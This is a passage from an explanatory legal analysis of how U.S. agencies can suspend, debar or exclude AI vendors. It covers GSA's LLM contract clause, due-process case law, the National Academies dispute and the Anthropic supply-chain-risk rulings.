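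These duties cover only changes to the model and breaches of the clause, so a contractor can have a serious incident without having to report it. A developer that deliberately loosened the image filters in a chatbot used by an agency would probably have to give notice, but the seven-day rule would not obviously apply if users discovered that an unchanged model had always been able to produce illegal images. OpenAI's testing accident would probably not require notice either, since it did not involve a model that agencies could buy. Federal buyers might learn about such events from the news.

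#### Who pays to remove the model?

If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for some of the cost of decommissioning the model, which means taking it out of service. The executive order required a term like this for vendors that failed to comply with the principles. GSA's final clause caps the liability at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order, which would be $50,000 on a $200,000 order.

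The cap works badly when a company sells access for almost nothing. Under xAI's OneGov agreement, each organization pays 42 cents, so a cap of a quarter of the order would be about ten cents. An agency that had built a system around such a model could spend months replacing it and recover practically none of the cost. A cap based on the cost of removal would protect agencies better, though small resellers might reasonably refuse to take on that much risk for a product they did not make.

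#### How far down the supply chain do the duties go?

The direct contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must pass it to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM and handle government data. According to Will, the contractor must now make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, whereas the June draft required "due diligence". *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the duty as best efforts to conduct due diligence, and a contractor could argue that trying hard was enough even if the checks were incomplete, so the new wording may be less strict than it sounds.

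A developer that only publishes a model for others to download never handles the government's data, so it would not become a subcontractor under GSA's definition. The company that runs the model would have to comply, but it might know little about how the model was trained. GSA also does not require contractors to pass down the rules on foreign control for models whose code, parameters and training data are all public. This exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the parameters, so it leaves out most of the popular "open" models.

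### Could the government use the clause for politics?

Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the near-disappearance of the Unbiased AI Principles. She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was technically and contractually. GSA could not drop it completely because the executive order still applies, so contractors must provide documents and testing methods related to the principles when the government asks.

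Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could decide that certain content was ideological and refuse to work with the company behind it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a significant improvement, with less scope for political misuse, but thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said several provisions could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

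The power to suspend use at any time increases this risk. Because an agency does not have to prove much, it can respond quickly to a dangerous fault, but it could also drop a model whose answers annoyed the administration. GSA could reduce the risk without slowing agencies down by requiring a written reason within, say, ten days after a suspension. This would also give GSA a record of which models had caused problems.

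### Does any of this affect the company's eligibility?

None of the three OMB memoranda mentions debarment or present responsibility. All three also do not apply when an agency assesses an AI application because its provider is the target, or potential target, of an enforcement action. M-25-21 gives the example of officials evaluating a tool to see whether it violates the law. Officials investigating xAI or OpenAI would therefore need standards from other sources.

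The remedies in GSA's clause apply to the model and the contract. The April 2026 amendment to Part 9 made a breach of the diversity clause a ground for exclusion, but no amendment does the same for a breach of GSA's clause. GSA also told its contracting officers to expect alerts from contractors about potential violations of the diversity clause and lawsuits over it.

An indirect link exists when a company breaks its contract, because *Subpart 9.4* lists willful failure to perform among the causes for debarment. Suppose a developer weakened the safeguards on a model it had sold to an agency and hid the change, despite knowing it had to give notice. The official could cite the breach of the notice requirement without relying on the catch-all, and the concealment would be strong evidence against trusting the company.

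The government also records terminations for default in its contractor integrity database. A vendor that refused to correct politically biased answers could therefore end up with a record that other contracting officers would see. But if the same vendor's chatbot gave members of the public dangerous medical advice, the database would contain no record of it as long as the company performed its federal contracts properly.

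Oddly, M-26-04 gives the government a clear way to terminate a contract when a model gives an ideological answer, but no equivalent when a model helps someone commit a crime. The difference reflects what the president asked OMB to address in 2025 and does not show that political bias is a better reason to distrust a supplier.

### What could a contracting officer do today?

If a model that an agency uses caused a serious incident outside government, the contracting officer would first have to check whether the contract contains GSA's clause. New GSA contracts for LLMs should include it, and GSA scheduled its addition to the Federal Supply Schedules for November 6, 2026. For other existing contracts, the officer can decide whether to seek a change.

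If the clause applies, the officer can suspend use of the model immediately, then test it and ask the company for documents. Without the clause, an agency can still tell its own employees not to use a chatbot, but it may have less power to test the model or to stop a contractor from using it inside another product. If the agency uses the model for high-impact decisions, its chief AI officer should also check whether M-25-21 requires the agency to stop using it.

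The officer can let the contract end instead of extending it. GSA has further options for the products it offers to other agencies. In July 2026, GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) announced new rules on supplier risk, including legal, compliance and cybersecurity problems. If the risk cannot be reduced, a GSA contracting officer can remove a product, refuse an extension, or cancel or terminate the contract. Removing a product would stop new orders for it from every agency that buys through the contract.

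A contracting officer can terminate a contract for cause only if the company has breached it, and harm to outsiders might not count as a breach. The officer could instead end the contract because the government no longer wants the work, but the company would then have no default on its record and might be owed money for work it had already done.

None of these steps requires a finding that the company is dishonest or incompetent. The officer could also refer the incident to the agency's suspending and debarring official, but the AI rules do not require a referral, even after an agency has stopped using a model because it was dangerous.

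## What limits have courts placed on excluding a contractor?

Courts let the federal government choose its suppliers, but before excluding a company for long, the government must tell it what it allegedly did wrong and hear its response. Officials must judge whether the company is fit now, and cannot exclude it as punishment for past wrongs or for criticizing the government. A company can sue if officials break these rules, but people who want a company excluded can almost never get a court to order it.

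### From free choice to a right to be heard

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), steelmakers sued Labor Secretary Frances Perkins over the minimum wages she had set for companies that wanted federal orders, arguing that she had misread the statute. The Supreme Court held that they had no legal right at stake, because the government, like a private buyer, could "determine those with whom it will deal" and on what terms.

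Congress and the lower courts have since made it much easier for suppliers to sue, but the government can still choose which supplier to buy from. An agency that compares two chatbots and buys the safer one does not have to give the losing supplier a hearing on its character. The agency only has to follow the rules of the competition, such as judging both products on the criteria it announced.

Debarment goes further than choosing a rival, but for a long time courts gave contractors little protection against it. The Congressional Research Service explains that judges saw government contracts as a privilege and thought only the loss of a right called for due process, the fair procedure guaranteed by the Fifth Amendment. As late as 1957, the Navy argued that a contractor had no standing even to contest his debarment. The D.C. Circuit (1957), the federal appeals court that hears many suits against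 agencies, assumed he had standing without deciding the question.

The same court settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964). The Commodity Credit Corporation, part of the Agriculture Department, had debarred a trading company without giving it written notice of the charges or a chance to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, wrote that the government could not act arbitrarily in declaring a company ineligible, even though the company had no right to a contract. The modern notice of proposed debarment traces back to this ruling.

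*Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972) extended the principle to suspensions. The Navy had suspended a ship repair company suspected of giving gifts to government employees. The D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency might need to act before hearing from a company, but only for a short time. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as allowing a suspension without prior notice and a chance to respond to last three weeks, but not five months. This is why the FAR lets an official suspend a company before hearing from it, but requires a prompt chance to respond.

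The judges also compared the "adequate evidence" needed for a suspension to the probable cause needed for an arrest. It can be less than a trial would require, but it must be more than "uncorroborated suspicion or accusation". A viral screenshot of a chatbot's answer would probably not be enough by itself, because anyone can fake one.

An AI company facing exclusion is unlikely to get a hearing that resembles a trial. In *A Long Overdue Update* (2025), Kara Sacilotto, a lawyer at Wiley, describes fact-finding hearings as uncommon and notes that many agencies have no administrative law judges or other staff to run them. Most cases consist of written submissions and meetings. This process may be adequate when everyone agrees what the model did, but it is a poor way to settle a dispute over which engineer knew about a fault and when.

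### Exclusion without the procedure

An agency can also shut out a company without starting debarment proceedings. Old Dominion Dairy Products sold dairy products to the military. Auditors reported three irregularities in its billing statements, and an Air Force contracting officer therefore decided that the company was not responsible enough to receive a contract. Nobody told the company about the allegations. A second contracting officer heard of the decision, concluded that the company lacked integrity and turned it down as well.

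In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that the Air Force had violated the company's right to due process. The court ruled that an officer who doubts a company's integrity must tell it about the charges as soon as possible, so that it can respond before losing the contract. It did not require a full hearing before every denial on these grounds.

Two doctrines come from the case, one of which lawyers call "stigma-plus". In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a police flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter, the Supreme Court held that damage to reputation (the stigma) does not by itself violate due process. A company must also show that it lost a legal right or status (the plus), such as the right to be considered for contracts. It is then entitled to notice and a chance to clear its name.

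The "plus" is often the harder part to prove. In *Trifax v. District of Columbia* (2003), a medical staffing company lost some city contracts after an inspector general criticized it in a report. The D.C. Circuit rejected the company's claim because the company had kept winning other government work, so the criticism had not broadly shut it out.

These limits leave agencies fairly free to publish their findings on AI models. If a government laboratory reported that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, and agencies kept considering the developer's bids, the developer would have little basis for a due process claim. It would also have trouble showing stigma, because a report on a product's faults does not necessarily accuse anyone of dishonesty. The developer would have a stronger claim if GSA publicly accused it of lying about its safety tests and told every agency to reject its bids.

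The other doctrine is de facto debarment, in which an agency in effect excludes a company without using the formal process. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have found it where officers repeatedly rejected a company on the same information, and where an agency's words or conduct showed that it meant to exclude the company. In *Art-Metal-USA v. Solomon* (1978), a federal court ruled against GSA, which had stopped giving contracts to a furniture maker, without using its debarment procedure, during a public scandal over the company's products.

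An AI incident could easily lead to the same mistake. Suppose contracting officers at six agencies read about the attack on Hugging Face and each declined, for that reason alone, to buy from OpenAI. If they acted separately, heard OpenAI's response and judged the risk to their own systems, the government would have a decent defense. If an official had instead emailed them all to exclude the company, OpenAI would have good evidence of de facto debarment.

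GSA's power to suspend use of a model at any time raises a similar problem. One agency that suspends one model has not excluded its maker. But if every agency suspended all of a company's models on instructions from above, and refused to buy replacements from it, a judge would likely treat that as an exclusion, whatever the contract clause was called.

### The company as it is today

The FAR forbids debarment as punishment, and judges have made that policy an enforceable limit. The Army debarred Martin Roemer, who represented manufacturers selling to military stores, for almost three years because it treated his criminal conviction as showing a lack of business integrity. *Roemer v. Hoffmann* (Sirica, 1976) records that both sides agreed debarment could not be a punishment. They disagreed over whether the debarring officer had given a "hard look" to everything relevant to the decision.

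Later tribunals cite the case for the rule that an official must weigh mitigating evidence even after proving a cause for exclusion. An administrative decision at HUD, the federal housing department, applied this rule to a man convicted of bribery, but added that an official may infer present unfitness from past acts. Another HUD decision says the question is whether doing business with someone currently poses a risk of injury to the government.

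The D.C. Circuit explained in *Robinson v. Cheney* (1989) that a contractor must have the opportunity to overcome "a blemished past" because otherwise an agency could use debarment to punish. In practice, a company that has replaced its managers or rebuilt its controls can insist that the official address that evidence, but not that the official be persuaded by it.

The need to show a present risk could matter more for AI companies than for most contractors, because they replace their products so often. An official who debarred xAI in 2027 over the images of December 2025 would need to explain why those images still showed a risk. The official might find that the same people still decide which safeguards to release, or that the company never examined how the failure happened. A written decision that described only the images would be weak, however shocking they were.

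The notice can also limit the grounds on which an official may debar a contractor. In *Friedler v. General Services Administration* (2017), a federal court in Washington faulted GSA for debarring a contractor on grounds it had not properly raised in its notice. If an official began a case over a model's outputs and later found that the company had misled investigators, the official would therefore be wise to send a new notice about the deception before relying on it.

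#### What if an agency kept buying?

An agency can undermine its case for excluding a contractor by awarding it contracts after learning of its misconduct. The Agriculture Department finished investigating Lion Raisins in May 1999 but did not suspend the company for falsifying raisin certificates until January 2001. In between, it awarded the company five contracts, each of which required a finding that the company was responsible.

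The Court of Federal Claims held the suspension arbitrary. It questioned how evidence that had not stopped five awards could now require immediate protection when nothing new had happened. The Congressional Research Service notes that commentators have strongly criticized the decision, and that some courts have followed it while others have distinguished it.

I think the critics have a point, because a contracting officer's quick check before an award is much less thorough than an exclusion case. Yet the ruling gives AI companies a useful argument. Agencies have kept doing business with model makers after well-publicized failures, and every new FAR contract requires a fresh finding of responsibility. If an agency knew the details of an incident when it signed, it will struggle to cite the same incident as an emergency a year later. New evidence would avoid the problem, and so might a suspension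 by a different agency that had not bought anything. Other transaction agreements would help a company less, since they fall outside the FAR and its responsibility check.

### Punishing a company for what it says

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and criticized its commissioners in public. They ended his contract, and he sued. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speaking on matters of public concern, much as it protects public employees.

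To claim this protection, a contractor must first show that its speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the government's decision to end the contract. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its legitimate interests as a buyer outweighed the value of the speech. The Court left open whether the protection also covers bidders with no existing government relationship. Most large AI developers already have federal agreements, so that question would matter mainly to newcomers.

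If a developer publicly attacks the administration's AI policy in June and its chatbot harms people in July, the criticism does not protect the company from exclusion. But an official who excludes it should expect to have to prove that a company with the same safety record and no history of criticism would have received the same treatment. Emails complaining about the company's politics would badly damage the government's case, as would a record of ignoring worse incidents at a rival friendlier to the administration. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a federal judge in the Northern District of California found unlawful retaliation of this kind.

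### Hesai and the Pentagon's list

On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied due process to an exclusion made through a published list. The case concerned Hesai, a Chinese company that makes lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. In January 2024, the Defense Department put Hesai on a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, reports that Hesai received no warning and no chance to respond.

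The list was first meant to inform Congress and the public. Congress later attached penalties, and since June 30, 2026, the department has not been allowed to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies. Listing a company is therefore close to debarring it from defense work, but without the FAR's procedure.

Hesai sued, and the department designated it again during the dispute. The company argued that it was entitled to see the material the department planned to rely on, and to have a meaningful chance to respond, before the new designation became final. According to the D.C. Circuit (2026), the trial judge held that any violation was harmless because Hesai had not shown that the lack of process harmed it. He did not decide whether the company was entitled to that process.

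The appeals court unanimously reversed. According to *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), a page from Akin, the law firm that represented Hesai, this was the first ruling that companies have Fifth Amendment protections before such a designation becomes final. Hesai may still remain on the list, because the department had published a new version in June 2026 that included the company again, this time with reasons in the unclassified part, as the amended statute requires.

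The court also ruled on a challenge by the Chinese drone maker DJI to the department's procedure, evidence and explanation. Garcia (2026), writing for the court, affirmed in part, reversed in part and sent the case back.

For an American AI company, *Hesai* matters most when the government acts outside the FAR. If due process covers a foreign company that the Pentagon links to China's military, a domestic developer placed on a similar list should have at least as strong a claim. The ruling probably changes less about ordinary suspensions, which are temporary and already give the company a chance to respond. Proposed debarment is easier to challenge, because months of exclusion before a decision are hard to reconcile with the short delay the court allowed in *Horne Brothers*.

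### The president and the National Academies

All of these protections depend on the official deciding the case with an open mind. A dispute over climate science has raised the question of what happens when the president announces a view before the official decides.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advise the government on science under a charter from Congress. They and the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's education arm, produce a manual that helps judges assess scientific evidence. The edition published in December 2025 included a new chapter on climate science. Republican state attorneys general complained that its authors favored lawsuits against oil companies. The Center then removed the chapter early in 2026, but the Academies left it on their own website.

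In March, a group of Republican attorneys general asked the administration to revoke federal grants. In a letter published by the Nebraska Attorney General, they argued that climate litigation funders had paid for the chapter, that a plaintiffs' lawyer had helped shape it, and that these conflicts breached legal duties, grant terms or public commitments. In May, 11 Republican lawmakers asked the White House to investigate whether to suspend or debar the Academies. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that contributors to the manual had already defended its peer review as "extensive and rigorous".

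On July 19, President Trump wrote on Truth Social: "I hereby order Federal Suspension and Debarment Officials to review this conduct". In the same post he called the manual "political fraud and false science". Inside Climate News' *Trump Lashes Out at National Academies of Sciences* reports that he did not identify any particular claim he disputed or give examples of misconduct by the researchers.

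The Academies withdrew the chapter on August 7 and announced an independent review of how they had produced it. They stressed that the review concerned their procedures, not the validity of climate science (National Academy of Sciences, *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual*, 2026). A spokesperson expected it to finish by the fall (Clark, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, 2026). The dispute was still open in late September, and no agency appears to have sent the Academies a formal notice of suspension or proposed debarment.

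Supporters of an exclusion could fairly say that a debarring official may properly consider concealed conflicts of interest and broken grant terms. Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026) argues that the real complaint is ideological, and points out that the administration is also seeking to debar Harvard. In his post, the president attacked the manual's conclusions and the politics of the people in charge, which supports that argument. But he also ordered a review, and an official who carried it out honestly might still find a breach of a grant.

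Two older cases suggest how a court might decide whether his post would invalidate a later debarment. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a man facing deportation claimed that the Attorney General had put his name on a list of "unsavory characters" before an appeals board ruled on his case. The Supreme Court held that if the regulations left the decision to the board's own judgment, the Attorney General could not dictate the result, and it gave the man a chance to prove that the Attorney General had done so. The FAR likewise gives the decision on debarment to a particular official.

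The other case, *Peter Kiewit Sons' v. Army Corps of Engineers* (1983), involved pressure from Congress over a construction company. The D.C. Circuit considered whether the pressure had actually affected the individual official's reasoning. Under that test, a hostile post would not be enough by itself. The Academies would need evidence from the record, such as an order to reach a certain result or a decision that copied the president's language. The government would argue that a president, unlike a senator, may direct executive officials.

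David Robbins, the former debarring official cited earlier, told Federal News Network in *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) that matters get complicated when the president offers "an apparent conclusion", or something that could be misread as one. He and Ashley Callen have advised organizations in this position to start building a record for their defense immediately, according to Jenner & Block's *In Law360, Trump Debarment Threat Calls for Targeted Defense Plan*.

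The same problem could defeat a sound case against an AI company. If a cabinet secretary announced on the day of an incident that the developer was dishonest and would never work for the government again, the developer's lawyers would cite the statement to challenge the debarment. The debarring official would then need to show that the decision was made independently, with evidence gathered after the statement, a real response to the company's arguments, and reasons that would stand without the secretary's opinion.

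### Can a competitor or the public force an exclusion?

A contractor generally cannot make an official suspend or debar another contractor. According to the Congressional Research Service, contractors cannot contest a refusal to debar a competitor, but they can contest a finding that the winner of a contract is responsible.

The leading case on the second kind of challenge concerned a contract for services at the US Navy's air station in Sigonella, Sicily, which the Navy awarded to a joint venture. A losing bidder, Impresa Construzioni Geom. Domenico Garufi, protested that a man connected with the winner had faced criminal proceedings in Italy over bid rigging and alleged links to the Mafia. The contracting officer had found the winner to be a responsible contractor without explaining why.

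In *Impresa v. United States* (2001), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in contract cases, held that courts can review a contracting officer's finding that a company is fit to receive a contract. Officers have wide discretion, courts presume that they acted properly, and officers usually do not have to write down their reasons. But the evidence about the winning bidder's integrity was serious enough for the court to order limited questioning of the officer under oath about what she had considered. When the case went back, the trial court found that her decision lacked a rational basis.

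A competitor of xAI or OpenAI could use the same approach. If an agency awarded xAI a chatbot contract that Google had also bid for, Google could argue that the contracting officer ignored the letter from 35 attorneys general about Grok's images. Google would need to have been a genuine contender with a direct economic interest in the award. The Government Accountability Office, which also hears bid protests, will consider such an argument if the officer unreasonably failed to consider relevant information that was available.

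Even a successful protest would achieve little beyond that contract. The officer might weigh the letter and reach the same conclusion with better reasons. The other agencies using Grok would be unaffected. Competitors with safety failures of their own may also hesitate to raise a rival's, because others could make the same argument against them in the next protest.

The public has even less power. Advocacy groups such as Public Citizen do not bid for contracts, so they cannot file bid protests. They could sue an agency for refusing to open a debarment case, but they would have to show that the refusal had injured them in particular. They would also have to overcome the presumption, set out in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

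In that case, prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that use. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. Such decisions involve choices about priorities and resources, which judges are poorly equipped to evaluate. The presumption can be overcome if Congress has told the agency when it must act. The FAR provides only that officials "may" debar, so it contains no requirement for a court to enforce.

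Challengers would have a stronger case under a law that requires an agency to consider exclusion before awarding a contract, such as the appropriations provision on corporations convicted of federal felonies. A court could conceivably order an agency to consider debarment under such a law, but it could not tell the agency what to decide.

Members of the public would also have difficulty getting into court by petitioning for a new rule on AI harms. The Administrative Procedure Act gives people a right to petition agencies for rules, but the same section exempts matters relating to public contracts.

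Private citizens have one indirect way to seek a contractor's exclusion. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company lied to obtain federal money can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any award. An engineer who saw an AI company give an agency false test results could bring such a case. A fraud judgment would be a listed cause for debarment, although the official could still decline to act on it.

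Critics of a company can also ask Congress to ban it by name, but the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or company without a trial. The Congressional Research Service warns that some statutory bans on contracting with particular companies could be bills of attainder. But in 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law barring federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company, because Congress had acted to protect federal networks from intrusion. A ban on using a particular AI company's models in federal systems would be easier to defend on that ground than a ban on buying anything from the company, especially if lawmakers had argued during debate that the company should be punished for what its chatbot did.

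## What did the Anthropic cases decide about excluding an AI vendor?

The Department of War excluded Anthropic in March 2026 because of a dispute over contract terms, not because its models had harmed anyone. But the resulting cases are the fullest court test so far of the government's power to exclude an American AI company. In August a federal judge in California threw out an exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252, partly because she found that the department was retaliating against the company for its speech. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713, and that exclusion was still in force in late November.

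### From the contract talks to the designations

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

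In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses", which Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then made general policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department held that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that no vendor should be able to veto its operations.

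On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei in person that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable. He also said that if Anthropic did not accept the term by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

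The next afternoon, President Trump posted on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and said that nobody who did business with the US military could do any business with it.

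The department wrote down its reasons only after these announcements, in a four-page memo dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model's behavior could drift as the company introduced new data. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations, become increasingly hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology in an operation that its existing terms allowed.

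That last complaint was about a comment an Anthropic executive made to a contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports in the court record linked the comment to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Before the exclusion, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

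Hegseth made the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of them the next day. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received the full determination under section 4713 on March 19, ten days after it had gone to court.

### Why did the department use supply chain powers?

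Nobody disputed that the department could stop buying Claude. But ending its own contracts would not have removed the model from products that contractors supplied, and the government later told the California court that ordinary procurement powers could not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Judge Rita Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo, and that the FAR already restricts subcontracts with excluded companies. She was right about the memo, but the government has a point about the FAR, because the restriction exempts off-the-shelf items and small subcontracts.

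Suspension or debarment would also have required a listed cause. Refusing a contract term is not one, and an official would have struggled to treat an open refusal as a sign of dishonesty. Under the supply chain statutes, the department had to show a risk to its systems but did not have to question the company's integrity, and Hegseth could make the decision himself.

| | Suspension or debarment | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
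|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed cause, or another serious cause affecting present responsibility | Risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate covered information technology |
| Who decides | Suspending and debarring official | Secretary of War, after a risk assessment and a joint recommendation by senior officials | Head of the agency |
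| Notice to the company | When the exclusion or proposal takes effect, with 30 days to respond | The statute requires notice only to Congress, though due process may require more | Before the decision, unless national security is urgent; then as soon as practicable |
| Scope | New awards across the executive branch | Purchases for the department's national security systems, including subcontracts | The agency's covered purchases, including subcontracts |
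| Duration | Suspension usually up to 12 months; debarment generally up to three years | No end date in Anthropic's case | No end date in Anthropic's case |
| Court review | Federal courts | A federal district court heard Anthropic's case | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

In early March, the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, whereas an ordinary suspension would have left existing contracts running.

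### The California ruling under section 3252

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. In the California case, it challenged the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. Judge Lin temporarily blocked all three on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

She found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Michael's memo was direct evidence, because he had listed the company's conduct in the press among the things that raised its risk level. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term quietly, and it could not. Its lawyers had told the court that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, which implied that the government would have acted even if Anthropic had accepted the term.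 The restrictions were also two years old, and no official had raised a supply chain concern until the argument became public.

The government argued that courts should give it more latitude because it was acting as a customer. Judge Lin replied that a customer can end a contract, but barring a company from all federal work and from dealing with private defense firms is a use of sovereign power. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test that courts apply to government contractors.

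She held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before it lost its right to compete for government work. The department had shown no emergency. She also found that notice would have been useful because the department had misunderstood how Claude worked. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department and outside cloud companies must test a new version before it can replace the old one.

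Judge Lin also ruled that Anthropic was not "an adversary" as section 3252 uses the term. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems through a globalized supply chain, and she read it as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. A vendor does not become a potential saboteur by openly insisting on a contract term. She wrote that the government's reading would let the Secretary apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

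The department also failed to follow the required procedure. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He stated that conclusion, but the record contained no discussion of any alternative. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

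The government's reasons changed during the case. In a March 17 declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the danger of a compromised update. The judge saw other signs that the stated fear was not genuine. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defense days before calling Anthropic a risk, and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

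The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The judge granted the company an injunction and set aside the designation, but left the department free to buy AI from other vendors. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

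### The D.C. Circuit ruling under section 4713

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against court management of military AI purchases "during an active military conflict".

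On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow the company's principles and builds in limits that had sometimes stopped government users from getting what they asked for. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

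Anthropic argued that Congress had meant the law for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, because the statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Katsas read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. The majority therefore judged Anthropic by its conduct, although Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble.

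Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes the behavior of each new version of Claude, and that the department could not be expected to use AI "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a clean break, because a narrower measure would have meant examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor, which would have been slow and expensive.

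Anthropic also lost its procedural arguments. Section 4713 normally requires an agency to hear from a supplier before excluding it, but the agency can postpone this if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The majority held that any mistake in claiming urgency was harmless. The department sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider, so the company could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The judges also rejected its constitutional claim, reasoning that the need to act quickly justified hearing from the company afterward.

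The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Katsas relied on the timeline, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only when the company refused the term. Hegseth's post was "pungent", but the majority read it as mainly about that refusal.

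### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not address the First Amendment. At the May hearing, she had said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Her opinion turns on the words around "manipulate". Congress listed it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she concluded that it must describe conduct of a similar kind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her view that the law targets "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" by "nefarious actors". She found support for this in the legislative history. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief on Anthropic's side.)

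She also wrote that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the department dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She worried that the company that replaced Anthropic would therefore have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not think Congress wrote the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on its product.

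The text partly supports both sides. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" suggests that the verbs before it are examples of manipulation, and sabotage is plainly hostile. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb, and a company can "extract data" without intending harm. Henderson is more persuasive on the consequences, because nearly all commercial software has usage limits and the majority gave no obvious way to tell an ordinary limit from a security risk.

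### How could two courts disagree on similar facts?

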